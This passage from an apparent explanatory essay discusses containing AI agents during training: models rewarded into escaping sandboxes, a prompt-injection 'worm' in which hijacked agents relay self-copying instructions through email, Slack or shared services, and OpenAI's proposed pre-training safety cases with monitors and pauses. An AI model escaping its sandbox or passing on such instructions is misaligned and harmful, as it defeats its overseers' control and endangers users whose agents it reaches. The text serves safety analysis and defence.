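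This is sensible, but during training, containment depends mostly on the sandbox because alignment provides little help. Training can also weaken several layers at once. If it rewards a model for working around restrictions, the model becomes more inclined to leave its sandbox and better at doing so. The main independent safeguard at that stage is monitoring, which OpenAI says gets harder as models become more capable.

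### Agents that pass on instructions

Green considers what happens when agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another. In a passage Willison quotes, Green says the notes that OpenAI's agents left in the shared package service point to "the two halves of a worm", a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One half is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that will pass the message to another agent.

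He then replaces the package service with email, Slack or shared documents, and the training runs with people's personal agents. Each agent reads and sends messages through services it has permission to use, so none has to break a barrier. An assistant that couldn't read messages from other people would be of little use. OpenAI researchers have found that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though Green notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test.

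Whether the message spreads depends on how many agents each hijacked agent sends it to and what share of them fall for it. Suppose each hijacked agent sends it to 50 others and 3% fall for it. Each agent then hijacks 1.5 more on average, and a single hijacked agent leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round alone. If only 1% fall for it, the average is 0.5, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about two agents in total. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores agents that receive the message more than once.

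Containment can reduce the first number by limiting whom an agent may contact, and better training can reduce the second. Neither measure has to be perfect, as long as the product of the two numbers stays below one. OpenAI now allows its research agents to communicate only with authorised agents. But an authorised agent can still pass on a bad message, and Anthropic warns that an agent may trust such a message more because it came from one of its own helpers.

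The answer to Green's question therefore depends on what the operator wants to contain. A sandbox can limit what a hijacked agent can do with its files, credentials and connections, but it can't make the agent ignore an instruction that arrived by a permitted route.

### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI would apply it earlier, to the decision to train a model.

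The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the case would cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, track how often the model recognises a test, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. A monitor would alert staff and automatically pause a run before it caused harm. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

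A developer needs the new model to test whether the sandbox can hold it. To address this, OpenAI proposes using checkpoints, versions saved during training, to attack the environment before later versions train there. This works best if ability grows gradually, because if a model improves suddenly between two checkpoints, the earlier one may miss a flaw that the later one can exploit. The developer also has to run the checkpoint somewhere, so OpenAI would require a safety analysis first.

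A safety case would have been useful in the Irregular incidents. It would require a developer who claims that a test machine is offline to cite evidence, and a failed attempt to connect is stronger evidence than a contractor's assurance. Writing the case would also expose assumptions that several safeguards share, such as reliance on a single package service or supplier.

Safety cases have serious limits. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The company that writes the safety case also wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would be far better than current practice.

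Common standards might help with Adler's objection about acting alone. In December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the limits. It suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist acknowledges that figures from different labs are hard to compare.

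A safety case also has to be able to stop a training run. OpenAI has made testing by teams of attacking agents part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, and it paused training in September after a model escaped. The pause is evidence that the company will stop after a failure. A stricter test would be whether it refuses to start a run because the safety case isn't good enough.
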